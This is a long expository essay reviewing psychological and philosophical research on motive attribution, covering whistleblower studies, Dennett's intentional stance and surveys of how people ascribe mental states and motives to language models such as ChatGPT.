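# Whether people read motives into language models as they do into one another

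## What it means to attribute a motive

Motive attribution is an observer's judgment about why someone acted. People make these judgments all the time, and they can praise or blame the same act depending on the motive they see behind it. Psychologists study how people do this, while philosophers and lawyers have long argued about what a motive is. Now that chatbots are in general use, people also have to make sense of what language models do, and it is an open question whether they explain a model's behaviour the same way they explain one another's.

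Take an employee who discovers that a colleague has been overcharging customers and hiding it in the accounts. She reports him to the firm's compliance department. Perhaps she thought it her duty. Perhaps she wanted to protect the customers. She may have had her eye on a promotion, or she may loathe the man and want to see him ruined. Nothing in the report itself need differ between these versions: she sends the same documents to the same office on the same day. An observer who remarks that "she did it for the promotion" has gone beyond anything that anyone saw. (Duty, helping, self-interest and harm also happen to be the four broad motives that, on present evidence, cover most of what people guess about one another.)

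### Motive, intention, goal, trait and cause

An intention is what an agent is set on doing, and a motive is the agent's purpose in doing it. In all four versions the employee intends to report the fraud, but her motive differs between them.

Criminal law relies heavily on the difference between intention and motive. In *The Unity of Motive*, Güver (2024) discusses the case of Inglis, in which a mother gave a lethal injection of heroin to her son, who was in a coma after a head injury. She intended to kill him, and her motive was to end what she took to be his suffering. The court convicted her of murder. On its reasoning, the verdict would have been the same if she had wanted to get rid of her least favourite child. Most people outside a courtroom would care a good deal about which motive she had.

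Legal theorists disagree about how deep the distinction between motive and intention goes, and Güver describes two camps. One holds that motives are distinct from intentions and give rise to them, so that a motive is something like an emotion or a character trait. The other treats a motive as a further intention beyond the act, as when the employee intends to report the fraud and, by reporting it, to get promoted. "She killed him out of compassion" seems to fit the first view, and "he entered the building to steal" the second. Güver proposes that both sentences name a desire. To kill out of compassion is to kill because one wants to end someone's suffering, and most emotion words that serve as motives can be explained the same way. A desire still differs from an intention. A dieter can want a burger for lunch and also want not to have one, but cannot intend both, because an intention settles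 what the dieter will do.

Anscombe (1957) held in *Intention* that a motive is not a cause, and that "motive" is a wider notion than "intention", since some motives concern the past. A man who says he killed someone because that person had killed his brother is citing a past event, and need not be naming any further result he hopes for. Naming other motives, such as friendship, is a way of interpreting the act as a whole. Such motives do not fit easily with the definition of a motive as an end, although Güver's method of unpacking removes much of the difficulty (revenge becomes a desire that the brother's killer suffer for what he did). The disagreement matters little for the study of observers, because someone who says that the employee acted "out of spite" and someone who says that she acted "to ruin him" have made more or less the same guess.

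"Goal" is a looser word than "motive". The employee wants to copy the accounts, get an appointment with the compliance officer, and have him believe her. These are all goals, but they are means to something further, and nobody would call them her motive. But if she wants the promotion for the money, and the money for a happy life, then her motive might seem to be happiness, and so might everyone else's, which would make the word useless. Güver avoids this by identifying the motive with what he calls the focal desire, the outermost desire that is actually guiding the agent, whose satisfaction would complete what she is doing. A woman queuing at an ice cream stand is motivated by the desire to eat ice cream, even if she would also like to live well. If she reaches into her bag and finds her wallet missing, her motive changes for the time being to finding the wallet. A person can also have two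 motives at once, as the employee would if she wanted both to be promoted and to get the customers their money back.

A trait lasts longer than a motive. "She is honest" describes the employee over years, whereas "she wanted to do her duty" describes her on the day she wrote to compliance. A person's motive also need not match their traits, since a spiteful person may report a fraud from duty. Knobe and Malle point out that if "disposition" means a personality trait, then psychologists cannot sort every explanation of behaviour into situations and dispositions. Their example is "He ran away because he thought there was a bear in the room", which cites a belief that is inside the man but is not part of his character. They therefore separate traits from other things within a person, such as emotions and bodily states, and single out reasons among the latter. Motives are reasons in their sense,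 which are the beliefs, desires and valuings that people most often cite when they explain something done intentionally.

Some explanations do not involve reasons. Suppose that the employee meant to send the accounts to a friend in another department, mistyped the address, and sent them to compliance instead. She was tired and the addresses are similar, which explains the mistake without giving her a motive for reporting anyone. Anscombe has a subtler example, a person who knocks a cup off a table because something startled her. Being startled is a mental event and it explains the broken cup, yet she did not break the cup for the sake of anything. Anscombe calls this a mental cause and distinguishes it from a motive. The distinction between motives and mere causes matters a great deal when the agent is a machine, because people can easily explain what a machine does by a mere cause, such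 as a bug in the software.

### Theory of mind and Dennett's three stances

Nobody can observe a motive directly. Psychologists call the capacity to infer motives and other mental states a theory of mind. Premack and Woodruff (1978), who studied chimpanzees, defined it as imputing mental states to oneself and to others, and listed purpose, knowledge, belief, doubt, guessing, pretending and liking among the states that humans infer. They considered it a "theory" because the states are not directly observable and because inferring them makes it possible to predict behavior. Attributing a motive is one use of this capacity, and people do it largely to predict what someone will do. A co-worker who thinks the employee reported the fraud out of ambition will expect her to keep quiet next time if reporting wouldn't help her get promoted.

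The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that something need not have a mind for us to attribute a motive to it, and his example was a computer that plays chess. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) distinguishes three ways an opponent could try to predict the computer's next move.

From the physical stance, the opponent uses the state of the hardware and the laws of nature to trace the electrical energy through the machine until it prints a move. No one could realistically do this, though it is possible in principle. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when someone predicts that a computer will do nothing because it isn't plugged in.

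An opponent who takes the design stance ignores the computer's physics and relies on knowing what each part is for. Anyone who has the program can work out the move by following its instructions step by step, provided that nothing malfunctions. In 1971, Dennett remarked that the best chess computers were already too complex for even their own designers to predict in this way.

That leaves the intentional stance. The opponent assumes that the computer is well designed to win at chess, and works out the most rational move given its goals, the rules and its information about the position. Dennett says it is then a small step to call the information its beliefs and the goals its desires. These predictions can fail if the opponent has misjudged the goals or the information, if the position has no single best move, or if a weak spot in the program makes it play badly. But they came true often enough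 to be useful, and no other method was manageable. People can also move between stances without contradicting themselves. The same person might take the intentional stance while playing, the design stance while improving the program and the physical stance while repairing the machine.

Chess is an easy example in one respect, because the rules supply the goal. An opponent can assume that the computer is trying to checkmate him, and never has to wonder whether it plays out of duty or to humiliate him. With the employee, the observer knows what she did but has to work out what she was trying to achieve.

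A language model comes with no such rule. Developers build one by adjusting its numerical parameters until it is good at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, most of it by people. They then train it further to strengthen the kinds of output that score well with human raters or on automatic tests, and whoever puts the model to use commonly adds written instructions. The model might therefore want to continue the text plausibly, to score well, to follow the instructions, or to bring about what the developer hoped for, or it might want nothing. None of these answers is as obvious as checkmate. The design stance doesn't settle the question either, because knowing how developers trained a model gives only rough expectations about what it will do in a particular case.

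### Inference, categories and priors

Suppose the firm instead had a language model sort its invoices, and the model found the same overcharging and emailed compliance about it. Someone in the office says, "It was trying to protect the customers." Whether she is interpreting the model as she would have interpreted the employee can be split into three questions, which can have different answers.

The first concerns the kind of inference. With the employee, an observer looks for an end that would make sense of the act and its circumstances. She could do the same with the model, but she could also say that somebody must have set it up to flag irregularities. That explanation takes the design stance and doesn't require the model to have an end. Some answers are hard to classify, such as "It was trying to finish its task", which gives the model a goal but leaves open whether it was finishing the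 task for the sake of something else.

People might not choose among the same motives for a model as for a person. They might look for an end and find one they would never ascribe to a colleague, such as getting a high score from a grader. Dennett describes a case that shows how people could make the same kind of inference without using the same categories of motive. Travellers reach a distant planet inhabited by creatures very unlike human beings. If natural selection has been at work there, the travellers can figure out what the creatures need, ascribe beliefs and desires to them on that basis, and predict what they will do. Dennett grants that this is anthropomorphism of a sort, but he calls it "conceptually innocent" because the travellers need only the notions of rationality, perception and action. They do not have to suppose that the creatures share any peculiarly human inclinations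 or pleasures, or motives such as duty and spite.

Last come the priors. A prior is how likely an observer thinks a motive is before she has seen the act. Probability theory gives a compact way of keeping it apart from the rest:

P(motive | act) ∝ P(act | motive) × P(motive)

The left side is how likely the observer thinks the motive is after seeing the act. On the right, the first term is how likely someone with that motive would be to act this way, and the second is the prior. The categories are the motives for which she does this calculation, and the inference is the multiplication. Separating categories from inference is useful even if people don't multiply probabilities in their heads.

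Suppose that observers consider only duty and spite, and that the employee took her story to a newspaper instead of to compliance. Suppose they also agree that a spiteful person would be three times as likely as a dutiful one to choose the newspaper. A friend who knows her as conscientious starts at four to one in favour of duty. After hearing about the newspaper, the friend moves to four to three and still thinks duty is the more likely motive, at about 57 per cent. A stranger who starts at even odds ends at one to three, which puts duty at 25 per cent. The two reason in the same way about the same act but reach opposite conclusions because they started with different odds.

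People could start from different assumptions about employees and models, for instance that a model is very unlikely to bear anyone a grudge. If they then give different answers about a model and a person, this alone does not prove that they read the model in a different way, because they may be reasoning in the same way from different assumptions. Similar answers do not prove that they read the two in the same way either, since someone can pick "it wanted to help" from a list of options without having inferred anything about goals.

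All three questions are about observers. Whether an observer attributes a motive is a separate question from whether the attribution is true. The same holds when people judge each other, since the whole office may be certain that the employee did it for the promotion and still be wrong. Dennett went further. He thought it misplaced to doubt whether the chess computer "really" has beliefs and desires, because an opponent will make the same predictions whatever he calls the things he ascribes to it. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal about how people read language models without settling whether the models have motives.

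There are three main views of how people interpret language models. The first is that people read a model much as they read one another, motives included. The second is that they see an AI system as a thing with no motive of its own, which does what its makers built it to do. The third is that when people talk about a model's motives, they either mean those of the company behind it or are only speaking figuratively, like a driver who complains that the car doesn't want to start.

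## The few categories people use for one another's motives

Psychologists took three of the four broad motives (helping, self-interest and harm) from research on how people divide points or money with strangers. They added duty only recently.

### Three ways of dividing points

Social value orientation is the weight a person habitually gives to other people's outcomes compared with their own. Psychologists measure it with simple choices. In one standard item, the chooser can take 480 points and give a stranger 480, take 540 and give 280, or take 480 and give 80.

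The last option looks pointless, since the chooser gets no more from it than from the even split. It makes sense only for someone who wants the stranger to do badly. Suppose that people value each option like this:

value = own points + w × the stranger's points

The weight w is how much a chooser values the stranger's points relative to their own. A prosocial chooser has a weight of +1 and values both equally. An individualistic chooser has a weight of 0 and ignores the stranger's points. A competitive chooser has a weight of −1 and counts every point the stranger gets as a loss.

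| Own points / stranger's points | Prosocial (w = +1) | Individualistic (w = 0) | Competitive (w = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 / 480 | 960 | 480 | 0 |
| 540 / 280 | 820 | 540 | 260 |
| 480 / 80 | 560 | 480 | 400 |

The three choosers each take the option with the highest value in their column, and they choose differently. The competitive chooser gives up 60 points to leave the stranger 200 points worse off.

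Few people will have a weight of exactly +1, 0 or −1. A chooser prefers the even split to 540/280 if w is above 0.3, and prefers 480/80 to 540/280 if w is below −0.3. Someone who cares about a stranger a fifth as much as about themselves therefore makes the same choice as someone who doesn't care about the stranger at all. The even split has the largest total, but it is also the best option for the stranger and the only equal one, so a person might choose it out of generosity or because they think equal shares are fair.

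Gollwitzer and Okimoto (2021), in *Downstream Consequences of Post-Transgression Responses*, took the three categories that social value orientation uses for what people want and applied them to what people think others want. A victim can punish or forgive a wrongdoer from any of the three motives. A man might forgive a friend to save the friendship, to stop having to think about the matter, or to enjoy making the friend feel small. On their account, the wrongdoer's reaction depends on which motive the wrongdoer sees. The motive is harder to guess here than when someone chooses 480/80, because all three motives can lead to the same act.

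### From the choice back to the motive

An observer who infers a motive is planning in reverse, working out what someone wants from what they do. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum developed this idea in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009). They showed people a figure moving around obstacles towards one of several possible goals, and asked which goal it was heading for. A mathematical model closely reproduced the answers. In the model, the figure takes an efficient path apart from occasional mistakes, and Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal from the path so far. In *The Naïve Utility Calculus* (2016), Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues proposed more generally that people expect others to weigh rewards against costs, and that even young children use this expectation to work out what someone likes and what they find difficult.

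The same method works for the points. Suppose an observer sees someone choose 480/80 and wonders why. Before seeing the choice, she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the person is prosocial, 30 per cent that they are individualistic and 10 per cent that they are competitive. (These priors are made up for this example.) She also expects people to make mistakes sometimes, but to make large mistakes less often than small ones. A common way to express this is to make the chance of each option proportional to e^(value/100), using the values in the table above. The 100 is also made up, and a larger number would mean that people choose more carelessly.

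| Motive | Prior | Chance of choosing 480/80 | Prior × chance | Probability after the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 0.60 | 0.014 | 0.009 | 5% |
| Individualistic | 0.30 | 0.262 | 0.078 | 47% |
| Competitive | 0.10 | 0.791 | 0.079 | 48% |

The observer can more or less rule out that the person is prosocial, because choosing 480/80 would be a very large mistake for a prosocial person. She can't tell whether the person is competitive or just careless, because an individualistic person loses only 60 points by choosing it. If the person chooses 480/80 a second time, the probability that they are competitive rises to 75 per cent. If their first choice had been 540/280 instead, she would have been about as uncertain, with a 51 per cent probability that they were individualistic and 42 per cent that they were prosocial.

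An observer who reasons like this can only find motives she has considered. If she sees the even split, she concludes with 86 per cent confidence that the person is prosocial, even if they chose it because they believe fairness requires equal shares. Duty isn't on her list, so she has in effect given it a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise.

### Duty as a fourth motive

Whistleblowing is a good test of whether three categories are enough. Its usual definition doesn't specify a motive, as Fischer and Gollwitzer note in *Personality Effects on Two Types of Whistleblowing Decisions* (2025), so a disclosure made out of spite still counts as whistleblowing.

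Brotzeller, van Houwelingen and colleagues (2025), in *Motive Attributions Shape Judgments of Whistleblowers' Moral Characters*, started by letting people describe someone's motives in their own words. They asked 201 people in Germany to imagine an insurance company whose staff gave potential customers bad advice about the risks and benefits of its products. An employee called Stephan found out. Depending on the version they read, he kept it to himself, told the company's compliance department, told the financial regulator, or told a national newspaper. The participants then wrote down why they thought he had done this and what he wanted to achieve.

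Two coders who did not know the research question sorted the answers, and could put one answer into several categories. They found prosocial motives in 52 per cent of the answers, individualistic ones in 36 per cent and competitive ones in 12 per cent. They also found what the researchers call a deontic motive in 31 per cent, meaning that Stephan did it because it was the right thing to do. The coders added this category while going through the answers that did not fit elsewhere. When Stephan kept quiet, nobody attributed a deontic motive to him, and people most often thought he was looking after himself.

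Duty differs from helping, though the two can look alike, because a person who acts from duty thinks morality demands the act whatever its consequences for themselves or anyone else. For example, someone could report a fraud on principle while expecting the report to do nobody any good. No value of w can represent this motive, because w only concerns who gets how much.

The researchers then wrote a questionnaire of twelve statements, three for each motive, all beginning "Dr Bauer wanted to". In the deontic statements, he wanted to follow a moral obligation, act in accordance with moral values or do the right thing. In the prosocial ones, he wanted to help, support or assist others. In the individualistic ones, he wanted to benefit himself, pursue his own interests or gain an advantage, and in the competitive ones, he wanted to harm others, humiliate them or make them look bad. People rate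 each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 6 ("strongly agree").

Brotzeller and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 125 people and then, after rewording the statement about pursuing his own interests, to another 742. Both groups imagined working as physicians in a hospital where a teammate, Dr Schmitt, had billed a health insurer for more services than some patients had received. A colleague, Dr Bauer, learned about it and did one of four things, as Stephan had. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, reanalysed the answers for a comparison with ratings by language models, and list the averages for each version. These are the averages for the larger group:

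| What Dr Bauer did | Deontic | Prosocial | Individualistic | Competitive | Moral character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept silent | 2.33 | 3.16 | 3.28 | 1.88 | 2.64 |
| Told the compliance department | 5.09 | 3.42 | 2.56 | 2.13 | 4.07 |
| Told the authorities | 4.86 | 3.16 | 2.67 | 2.29 | 3.87 |
| Told a newspaper | 3.49 | 2.66 | 3.68 | 3.74 | 2.83 |

In the smaller group, Wu and Dreher found that deontic ratings were 2.55 points higher for disclosure of any kind than for silence (95 per cent confidence interval 2.03 to 3.07). Competitive ratings were 0.66 higher (0.28 to 1.05), individualistic ratings were 0.80 lower (0.38 to 1.22), and prosocial ratings hardly differed (−0.01, with an interval from −0.50 to 0.48). The averages for the larger group imply similar changes, of about +2.2 for deontic, +0.8 for competitive, −0.3 for individualistic and −0.1 for prosocial.

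Oddly, people thought Dr Bauer no more eager to help when he reported a fraud than when he ignored it. This may be because the prosocial statements don't specify whom he wanted to help. He might have kept silent to protect Dr Schmitt, or spoken up to protect the insurer or the patients. Nobody asked the participants whom they had in mind, so the ratings can't confirm or rule out this explanation.

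The rise in competitive ratings comes mostly from telling a newspaper. In the larger group, compared with silence, telling the compliance department raised the ratings by only a quarter of a point, while telling a newspaper raised them by nearly two points. We would expect this if observers infer the motive from the choice. A physician who only wants the billing to stop can go to the compliance department, so going to the press is some evidence that he wants something else, such as publicity or revenge. The scenario makes this inference easier than it often is in practice. Many real whistleblowers go public only after an internal report has got nowhere, and the participants read nothing about any earlier report.

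All four averages for the newspaper version are near the middle of the scale. A typical participant may have thought Dr Bauer had mixed motives, or some participants may have seen him as a hero and others as a troublemaker. Participants could agree both that he wanted to do the right thing and that he wanted to humiliate Dr Schmitt, because their ratings didn't have to add up to 100 per cent, as the three probabilities did in the example with the points.

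### Motives and moral character

The last column of the table is the average rating on sixteen traits, such as honest, fair and loyal. People in both groups thought best of Dr Bauer when he told the compliance department and worst of him when he said nothing. The larger group rated him only slightly higher for going to the newspaper than for saying nothing.

Those who saw a deontic motive also tended to think well of his character. In the larger group, the correlation with character was 0.78 for the deontic motive (1 would be a perfect match), 0.54 for the prosocial, −0.42 for the competitive and −0.51 for the individualistic. Brotzeller and colleagues also put all four motives and the four versions of the story into one statistical model. Other things being equal, a rating one point higher on the deontic scale went with a character rating 0.32 points higher. The figures for the other motives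 were +0.22 for prosocial, −0.15 for competitive and practically nothing (−0.01) for individualistic.

People who thought Dr Bauer was out for himself thought less of him, but apparently only because they also tended to think he cared less about duty or was more malicious. Someone who believed he wanted both to do the right thing and to get ahead would not have thought much worse of him for his ambition.

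These numbers call for caution. The researchers varied what Dr Bauer did but measured his perceived motives without varying them, so they can't tell whether people judged his character by his motives or inferred his motives from an impression of his character. The deontic statements also overlap with the character traits. It would be strange for participants, who knew nothing else about him, to agree that he wanted to act in accordance with moral values but deny that he was principled.

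One such act may also reveal little about a person. Fischer and Gollwitzer measured the personalities of 724 people and asked them a week later what they would do about dangerous cost-cutting at a hospital. Six broad personality traits together explained about 3 per cent of the variation in whether people would report it and 4 per cent in whether they would do so inside or outside the hospital. The case was imaginary, but the results give little support to the idea that observers can tell what kind of person someone is from where they would report wrongdoing.

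### Whether there are really only four

The coders in the open-answer study started with the three categories from Gollwitzer and Okimoto and a fourth for everything else. They would therefore find those three if people mentioned them at all, and would notice other motives only if they didn't fit. But the coders had no instruction to look for duty, so finding it is better evidence than finding the other three.

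Even after the researchers had added duty and a few rarer categories, such as revenge and a wish for transparency, at least one coder found a motive that fitted none of the categories in 31 per cent of the answers, the same share as mentioned duty. One participant, for instance, thought that Stephan wanted to do something quickly, no matter how. The two coders agreed much less about these other motives than about the four main categories, and the researchers counted an answer if either coder had found one, which inflates the figure. Many of these answers also mentioned one of the four main motives. But a sizeable minority of people evidently described motives that the four categories do not capture.

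In the larger group, the twelve statements fell into four clusters of three, which means that people distinguish the four motives from one another. But the researchers wrote the statements to measure those four motives, so the questionnaire can't show whether a motive is missing.

The list is also short because the categories are wide. *Making sense of punishment* (de Vel-Palumbo, Twardawski and Gollwitzer, 2023) divides the prosocial motive by whether the punisher wants to bring the offender back into the community, do something for the victim, or protect society. It lists self-interest and harm as further motives. Across four studies with 1,189 people, those who had been punished responded better if they thought the punisher wanted to repair their relationship with the group than if they thought the punisher was acting out of malice or self-interest, or even for the victim's sake. Recording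 the motive only as "prosocial" loses a distinction that matters to the offender.

All three whistleblowing studies took place in Germany and were about fraud or bad advice at work. They didn't examine why people do things like learn the piano or phone an old friend. Even among acts that affect other people, German readers of a story about insurance might think of duty more readily than readers elsewhere would, and these samples can't show whether they do.

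### Fear and greed

People give a different list of motives when they explain behaviour in a game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does at least as well by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, but all of them do better if everyone cooperates than if nobody does. Van Lange, Liebrand and Kuhlman (1990), in *Causal Attribution of Choice Behavior in Three N-Person Prisoner's Dilemmas*, had 150 Dutch participants play a five-person version. Everyone received 15 guilders and could put half of it into a common pool. A player whose four partners all contributed got a bonus of 15 guilders.

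A player might keep the money out of greed, because he would still get the bonus if the others contributed, or out of fear, because he would lose his 7.50 guilders for nothing if he contributed and the others didn't. The experimenters also ran a version that removed the reason for fear by returning a player's contribution unless all the others contributed, and another that removed the reason for greed by giving a smaller bonus to those who held back. Each participant played one version, wrote down the most likely reason why an imaginary player had contributed or held back, and rated that reason on 80 statements.

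The ratings formed four groups, which the researchers called fear, greed, concern for others and ignorance. People took the payoffs into account largely as one would expect from inverse planning. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated fear as an explanation for not contributing at 3.34 when fear was the only good reason for it, and at 2.35 when greed was. They rated greed at 3.82 when greed was the only good reason and at 2.52 when fear was. But contrary to that expectation, they also thought that a player who did contribute was more fearful in the version with nothing to fear than in the other two. The researchers suggest that people ruled out greed because the player had passed up the chance to profit, and settled on fear because it was the other explanation they had in mind.

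Fear and greed would both count as individualistic among the four motives, because in either case the player is looking after himself. But they lead to different predictions, since a player who held back from fear should contribute once he can get his money back and a greedy one should not. The statements about greed also combine "wants to earn as much as possible" with "wants to get more than others", although the distinction between the two is central to social value orientation. Brotzeller and colleagues similarly found that people in their larger group who saw an individualistic motive often saw a competitive one too (correlation 0.58). Observers may well find it harder to separate selfishness from hostility than the choice between 540/280 and 480/80 would suggest.

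People often attributed choices they had not made themselves to ignorance, which is not a motive. Those who had contributed thought that holding back showed more ignorance than contributing (2.31 against 1.45), while those who had held back thought that contributing showed more (2.19 against 1.63), although both groups were judging the same choices with the same payoffs. An observer's own preferences evidently affect whether she looks for a purpose behind an act or concludes that the other person hasn't thought it through.

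### Longer lists and lasting motives

*Navigating Motivation* (2021) lists seven motives taken from psychology, neurobiology and economics: care, affiliation, achievement, power, consumption, anger and fear. The researchers had 79 people in Leipzig sort words such as "helpful" and "ambitious" into seven boxes, one for each motive. Of 304 words, 213 went into one box significantly more often than into any other. People can therefore tell at least seven kinds of motive apart when they are given a box for each.

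The researchers then looked for broader dimensions that would explain how people had sorted the words. One separated care, affiliation and fear from power, achievement and consumption, and another separated anger and fear from care, consumption and achievement. They accounted for only 44 per cent of the variation between them, so replacing the seven motives with these two dimensions loses more than half of the information. None of the seven motives was duty. The seven also divide self-interest much more finely than the four categories do. Under the four, a person who reports a fraud to get power over a department and one who does it for a cash reward would both count as individualistic. But the participants were sorting words, not explaining an act, so the study doesn't show that people would use all seven categories for Dr Bauer.

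Personality psychologists often use a shorter list: achievement, affiliation and power. In *Motive Perception at First Impressions*, Bassler, Dufner and Denissen (2023) recorded 119 people in casual conversations averaging about three minutes. Thirty students who did not know them watched or listened to the recordings and rated their motives. The ratings of all three motives were related to how the people described themselves. For affiliation and achievement, the ratings were also related to indirect measures, such as the stories people wrote about ambiguous pictures.

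These motives are lasting dispositions, closer to what the previous section called traits than to the purpose of a single act. An observer who knows that an employee craves achievement has reason to consider an individualistic motive more likely, but still has to work out why the employee reported the fraud.

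## The view that people read language models as they read people

On this view, the office worker who says that the model "was trying to protect the customers" does what she would have done with the employee. She sees an act, looks for a goal that would explain it, and finds one. The argument starts from the claim that people read minds into almost anything that behaves as though it had a goal. Conversation prompts this more strongly than most other behaviour, since until recently only people could hold one. Language models now hold long, fluent conversations with a great many people. If all this is right, people should readily read minds into language models, and then motives as well.

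The evidence is good for the start of this argument and gets thinner as it goes on.

### What people saw in three moving shapes

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) filmed cardboard cutouts of a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc frame by frame. In the film, which lasts about two and a half minutes, the shapes move near a rectangle with a flap that opens and closes like a door. The two triangles knock against each other, the large one follows the disc around inside the rectangle, and the small one opens the flap and the disc gets out. After the other two have gone, the large triangle hits the rectangle until its walls break.

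The researchers showed the film to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened. Thirty-three described living beings, mostly people (two saw birds), and nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she turns up with another man, and the two men fight. The remaining participant described almost everything in geometric terms, though by the end she was also calling the large triangle "he".

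Another 36 women were told to treat the shapes as people, and answered questions such as why the two triangles fought. Half thought that two men were fighting over a woman, and three more thought they were fighting over the disc, but without any romance. Eleven put the fight down to the large triangle's personality: he was a bully and needed no further reason. Two thought that the smaller shapes had teased him, one thought they wanted back a house he had taken from them, and one saw an angry mother punishing her children for coming home late. Most of the women explained what the triangle wanted on a particular occasion, which goes well beyond agreeing that a triangle can want something.

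A third group of 44 watched the film backwards. All but two still saw people, but their stories varied much more. One participant saw a prisoner whom the other two characters had come to kill, and another saw a couple quarrelling over their child. The shapes were the same, so the participants must have taken their cues from the motion, which fits the idea of inverse planning.

Heider and Simmel animated a small drama, however, so their film isn't a fair sample of moving objects. They wrote in their own list of scenes that the triangles "fight", because they found a purely geometrical description too complicated. They showed that people see motives in behaviour that someone has made to look motivated. This limitation matters less for language models, because developers train them on text that people wrote, usually for a reason.

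*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews several explanations of why people see minds so readily. One comes from Justin Barrett, who proposed it to explain the origins of religion. An animal that mistakes a bush moving in the wind for a predator loses very little, but one that mistakes a predator for a bush may die, so it is safer to see agents too often than to miss one. If Barrett is right, we should expect people to err towards seeing agents where there are none. But his explanation gives no reason to expect them to attribute one motive rather than another.

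### Conversation as a cue

A chatbot offers only text, with nothing like the triangles' chase. Descartes would have thought text was better evidence of a mind. As Freire and colleagues recount, he held that the only reliable outward sign of thought was the ability to arrange words to suit indefinitely varied circumstances, which he believed no machine could do. Language models now have this ability without a human mind. The reviewers propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for people's tendency to perceive a mind behind coherent and responsive text, much as they perceive a face in a cloud.

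People have also read far cruder programs as they read people. Users of ELIZA, an early chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote, credited it with understanding because of quite superficial cues. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever argue that this impression soon wears off with ELIZA but lasts through long exchanges with a language model. Freire and colleagues reply that a more convincing performance doesn't show that the impression is correct, and might only strengthen the illusion. But a stronger illusion would still support the view that people read models as they read people.

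Computers could prompt social behaviour even without holding a conversation. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviews a series of experiments in which people applied social rules to computers without thinking about it. People applied gender stereotypes to the computers and carried over habits such as politeness and reciprocity.

In the 1994 politeness experiment, participants took a short lesson on American culture on a desktop computer, followed by a test. They then read on the screen that they had answered eight of the twelve questions correctly and that the computer had taught them extremely well. Ten of them rated the session on the same computer, and ten on an identical one in the next room. The average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other. People usually give a kinder answer to someone who asks about himself than to a third party, and the participants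 seemed to extend this courtesy to the computer.

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors", the name Nass and his colleagues gave their theory.) Both groups averaged 5.7. Heyselaar suspects that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new, and that chatbots will lose the effect too. Alternatively, participants in 2022 may have assumed that the two computers shared their data and been polite to both, or the original result, from ten people a group, could have been a fluke.

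*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* defends the theory on the grounds that language models are still new and give richer social cues than desktop computers did. *Designing Personality-Adaptive Conversational Agents for Mental Health Care* cites the psychologist B. J. Fogg for the claim that interactive language is one of the most salient cues. Both points are plausible reasons to expect the effect with language models, but neither is a measurement of it. Politeness is also weak evidence that people read motives into machines. People can be polite to a machine out of habit, and Nass and Moon themselves denied that anthropomorphism could explain their results.

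### When people anthropomorphise

*On Seeing Human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposed that people's tendency to anthropomorphise something depends on how easily knowledge about people comes to mind, how much they want to understand and predict the thing, and how much they want company. Everyone knows human minds better than any other kind, so this knowledge is the easiest guide to use for something unfamiliar, particularly if it resembles a person.

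All three factors should lead people to read a chatbot that writes in the first person as they would read a person. Its replies resemble a person's, so they bring people to mind. The replies are also hard to predict, and few users know enough about how the model works to try predicting them any other way. The chatbot is also available at any hour to someone who is lonely. The theory still allows for differences between users. Someone who knows a good deal about how models work may use that knowledge to correct a first impression that the model meant something by what it wrote.

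Research on robots broadly supports the idea that resemblance and behaviour matter. *Mental State Attribution to Robots* (Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, 2022) reviewed 155 studies and found that people attribute mental states least to computers, more to robots and most to other people. These differences appeared to depend on whether the machine interacted socially. Attributions also varied with the robot's appearance and behaviour, and with the age and motivation of the person judging it. It is hard to say where a language model belongs in this ranking. Having no body makes it more like a computer, but it interacts through language far better than most of the robots in those studies could.

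### What people say about language models

Surveys have since asked people about language models directly. In an early one, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) asked 300 US adults in July 2023 whether ChatGPT was conscious. On a scale from 1 (definitely not conscious) to 100 (definitely conscious), 33 per cent chose 1, and the average was about 26. The other two-thirds include everyone who chose 2, so it would be misleading to report that two-thirds of Americans think ChatGPT might be conscious.

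Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 US adults the same question in the summer of 2024. This time 43 per cent chose 1, the average was 21.5, and the median was 6. The researchers attributed the drop to differences between the samples, since other evidence suggests that people who use ChatGPT more see more consciousness in it.

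The participants also rated how capable ChatGPT was of twenty other mental states, which fell into two groups. The ten that the researchers call intelligence, including planning, deciding, reasoning and memory, had an average rating of 59. The ten they call experience, including hope, guilt, pleasure and resentment, averaged 12. People evidently attribute some parts of a mind to ChatGPT more readily than others.

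This unevenness may affect which motives people ascribe to a model. People gave ChatGPT fairly high marks for planning and deciding, which an agent needs in order to pursue an end. But some of the motives that people ascribe to one another also seem to require feelings. Someone who can't feel resentment is unlikely to act out of spite, and it would be odd to have a sense of duty without being able to feel guilt. So even people who interpret a model's behaviour in terms of ends may consider some ends much less likely for a model than for a colleague.

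#### What the attributions predicted about trust

Colombatto and colleagues also tested whether these ratings predicted trust. Participants answered forty questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, and it was right about as often as the participants were (62 to 63 per cent of the time). Participants switched in 58 per cent of the cases where the advice contradicted their answer.

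People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched more often. Among those who saw almost no feeling in it, people who rated its intelligence ten points higher switched about three percentage points more often. Those who attributed more experience to it switched somewhat less. Consciousness ratings had a very weak negative correlation with switching (−0.10), and there was strong evidence against a positive one. Yet people who considered ChatGPT more conscious were also more likely to say they trusted its advice in general (correlation 0.25).

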